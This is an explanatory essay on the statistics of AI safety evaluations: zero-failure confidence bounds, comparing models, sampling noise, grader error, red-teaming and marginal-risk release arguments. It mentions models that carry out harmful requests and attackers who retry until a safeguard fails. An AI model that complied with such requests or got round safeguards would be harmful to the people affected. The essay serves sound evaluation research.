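Safety tests often look for behavior that a model rarely shows. Suppose testers give a model 100 chances to do something harmful and it never does. The true failure rate could still easily be 2%. A model that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 100 trials without a failure, so the upper 95% confidence bound is about 3%. After n independent trials with no failures, the bound is roughly 3/n.

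Such a bound may be too loose to be useful. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 90% chance of a perfect record in 100 trials, yet it would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

Comparing two models is even harder. If one model fails 0 times in 100 and another fails 3 times, Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 0.25. The second model would have to fail six times for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. A table would show the two models at 100% and 97%, which readers could easily take for a real difference.

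Sampling noise alone can produce a whole band. If five models each fail 1% of the time and are tested on 100 trials each, there is a 90% chance that at least one never fails and a 34% chance that at least one fails three or more times. It is therefore quite possible for five equally safe models to form a safety band from 97% to 100%.

The calculations assume independent trials and perfect grading. Ten attempts at each of ten situations may count as only ten independent trials, which would raise the upper bound from 3% to 26%. A grader that wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as harmful would produce about one false failure per 100 trials, as many as the true failures of a model that fails 1% of the time.

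Testers can observe more failures by choosing situations in which models are likely to misbehave, or by hiring people to attack the safeguards. This makes it easier to tell two models apart, but the failure rate no longer describes ordinary use. For misuse, even an accurate average failure rate can understate the risk, because an attacker can keep trying. If a safeguard fails on 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

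### A band of unsafe models

Measuring a band precisely doesn't make it a standard of safety. If five reference models carry out between 20% and 40% of the harmful requests they receive, a candidate that carries out 30% is inside the band. Testers could narrow every confidence interval by adding thousands of requests, but the candidate would still carry out about 30% of them.

Someone first has to judge the reference models acceptable by means other than comparison, such as a bottleneck assessment or a threat simulation. Evaluators can then use a relative capability assessment to extend that judgment to a similar model.

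OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss-120b on the grounds that open models nearly as capable already existed. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already there. It can be a sound reason to release a model, but it shows only that the release changes little. It can hold even if the existing models are dangerous, in which case the new one is dangerous too. It can fail if the new model is cheaper to run, easier to adapt for harm, or better at the one task that attackers find hard.

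Some developers have added marginal-risk clauses to their safety rules so they can take competitors' releases into account. The AI Office discussed these clauses with the Code's signatories in July 2026. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German trade article, reports that the office will accept them only in exceptional circumstances and with strict requirements for evidence and procedure.
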